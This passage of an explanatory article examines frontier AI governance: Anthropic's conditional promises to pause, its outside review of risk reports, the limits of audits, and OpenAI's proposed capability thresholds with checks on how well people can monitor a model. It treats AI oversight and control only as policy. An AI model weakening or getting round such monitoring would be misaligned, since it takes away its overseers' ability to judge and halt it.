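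Anthropic still promises to delay if a model crosses its AI research threshold and either of two conditions holds. The first is that Anthropic clearly leads and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is that all its close competitors have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement when commercial pressure would be greatest.

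### What can outside reviewers decide?

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if two conditions are met: the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its AI research threshold, and redactions prevent readers of the public version from assessing the report's conclusions. People inside Anthropic's governance structure judge whether both conditions are met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, can also request a review at any time.

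The terms of the review are fairly strong. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see all or nearly all of the report. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its reasoning. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report and could object if the public version was misleading. But the reviewers can't overrule the company. Anthropic says there are no established organisations or procedures for this kind of review, so it is treating the arrangement as an experiment. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

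Illinois will require audits, and six companies have promised the White House audits too, which will bring in more outsiders. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly. That is useful, but a company could pass such an audit with a threshold set far too high. Anthropic's yearly outside review has this limitation because it checks whether the company followed its procedures and excludes "substantive outcomes". To rule on a threshold, an auditor would need a standard that the company hadn't written, access before release and the power to delay a decision.

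In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested using perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each actual next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

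Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, adds that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. A measure of skill would therefore trigger the duty, and effective supervision would be part of meeting it. Developers would gain nothing by adding a nominal reviewer, because they would have to show that monitoring works.

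But perplexity alone would be a poor trigger, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long, independent tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI would also use other tests, which could help, but according to the summary, there is no first threshold and no standard for passing the monitoring check. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is too harsh for a first attempt. OpenAI says that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and a common rule could reduce that problem. But the companies would still have to agree on who reviews the evidence and who can order a pause.
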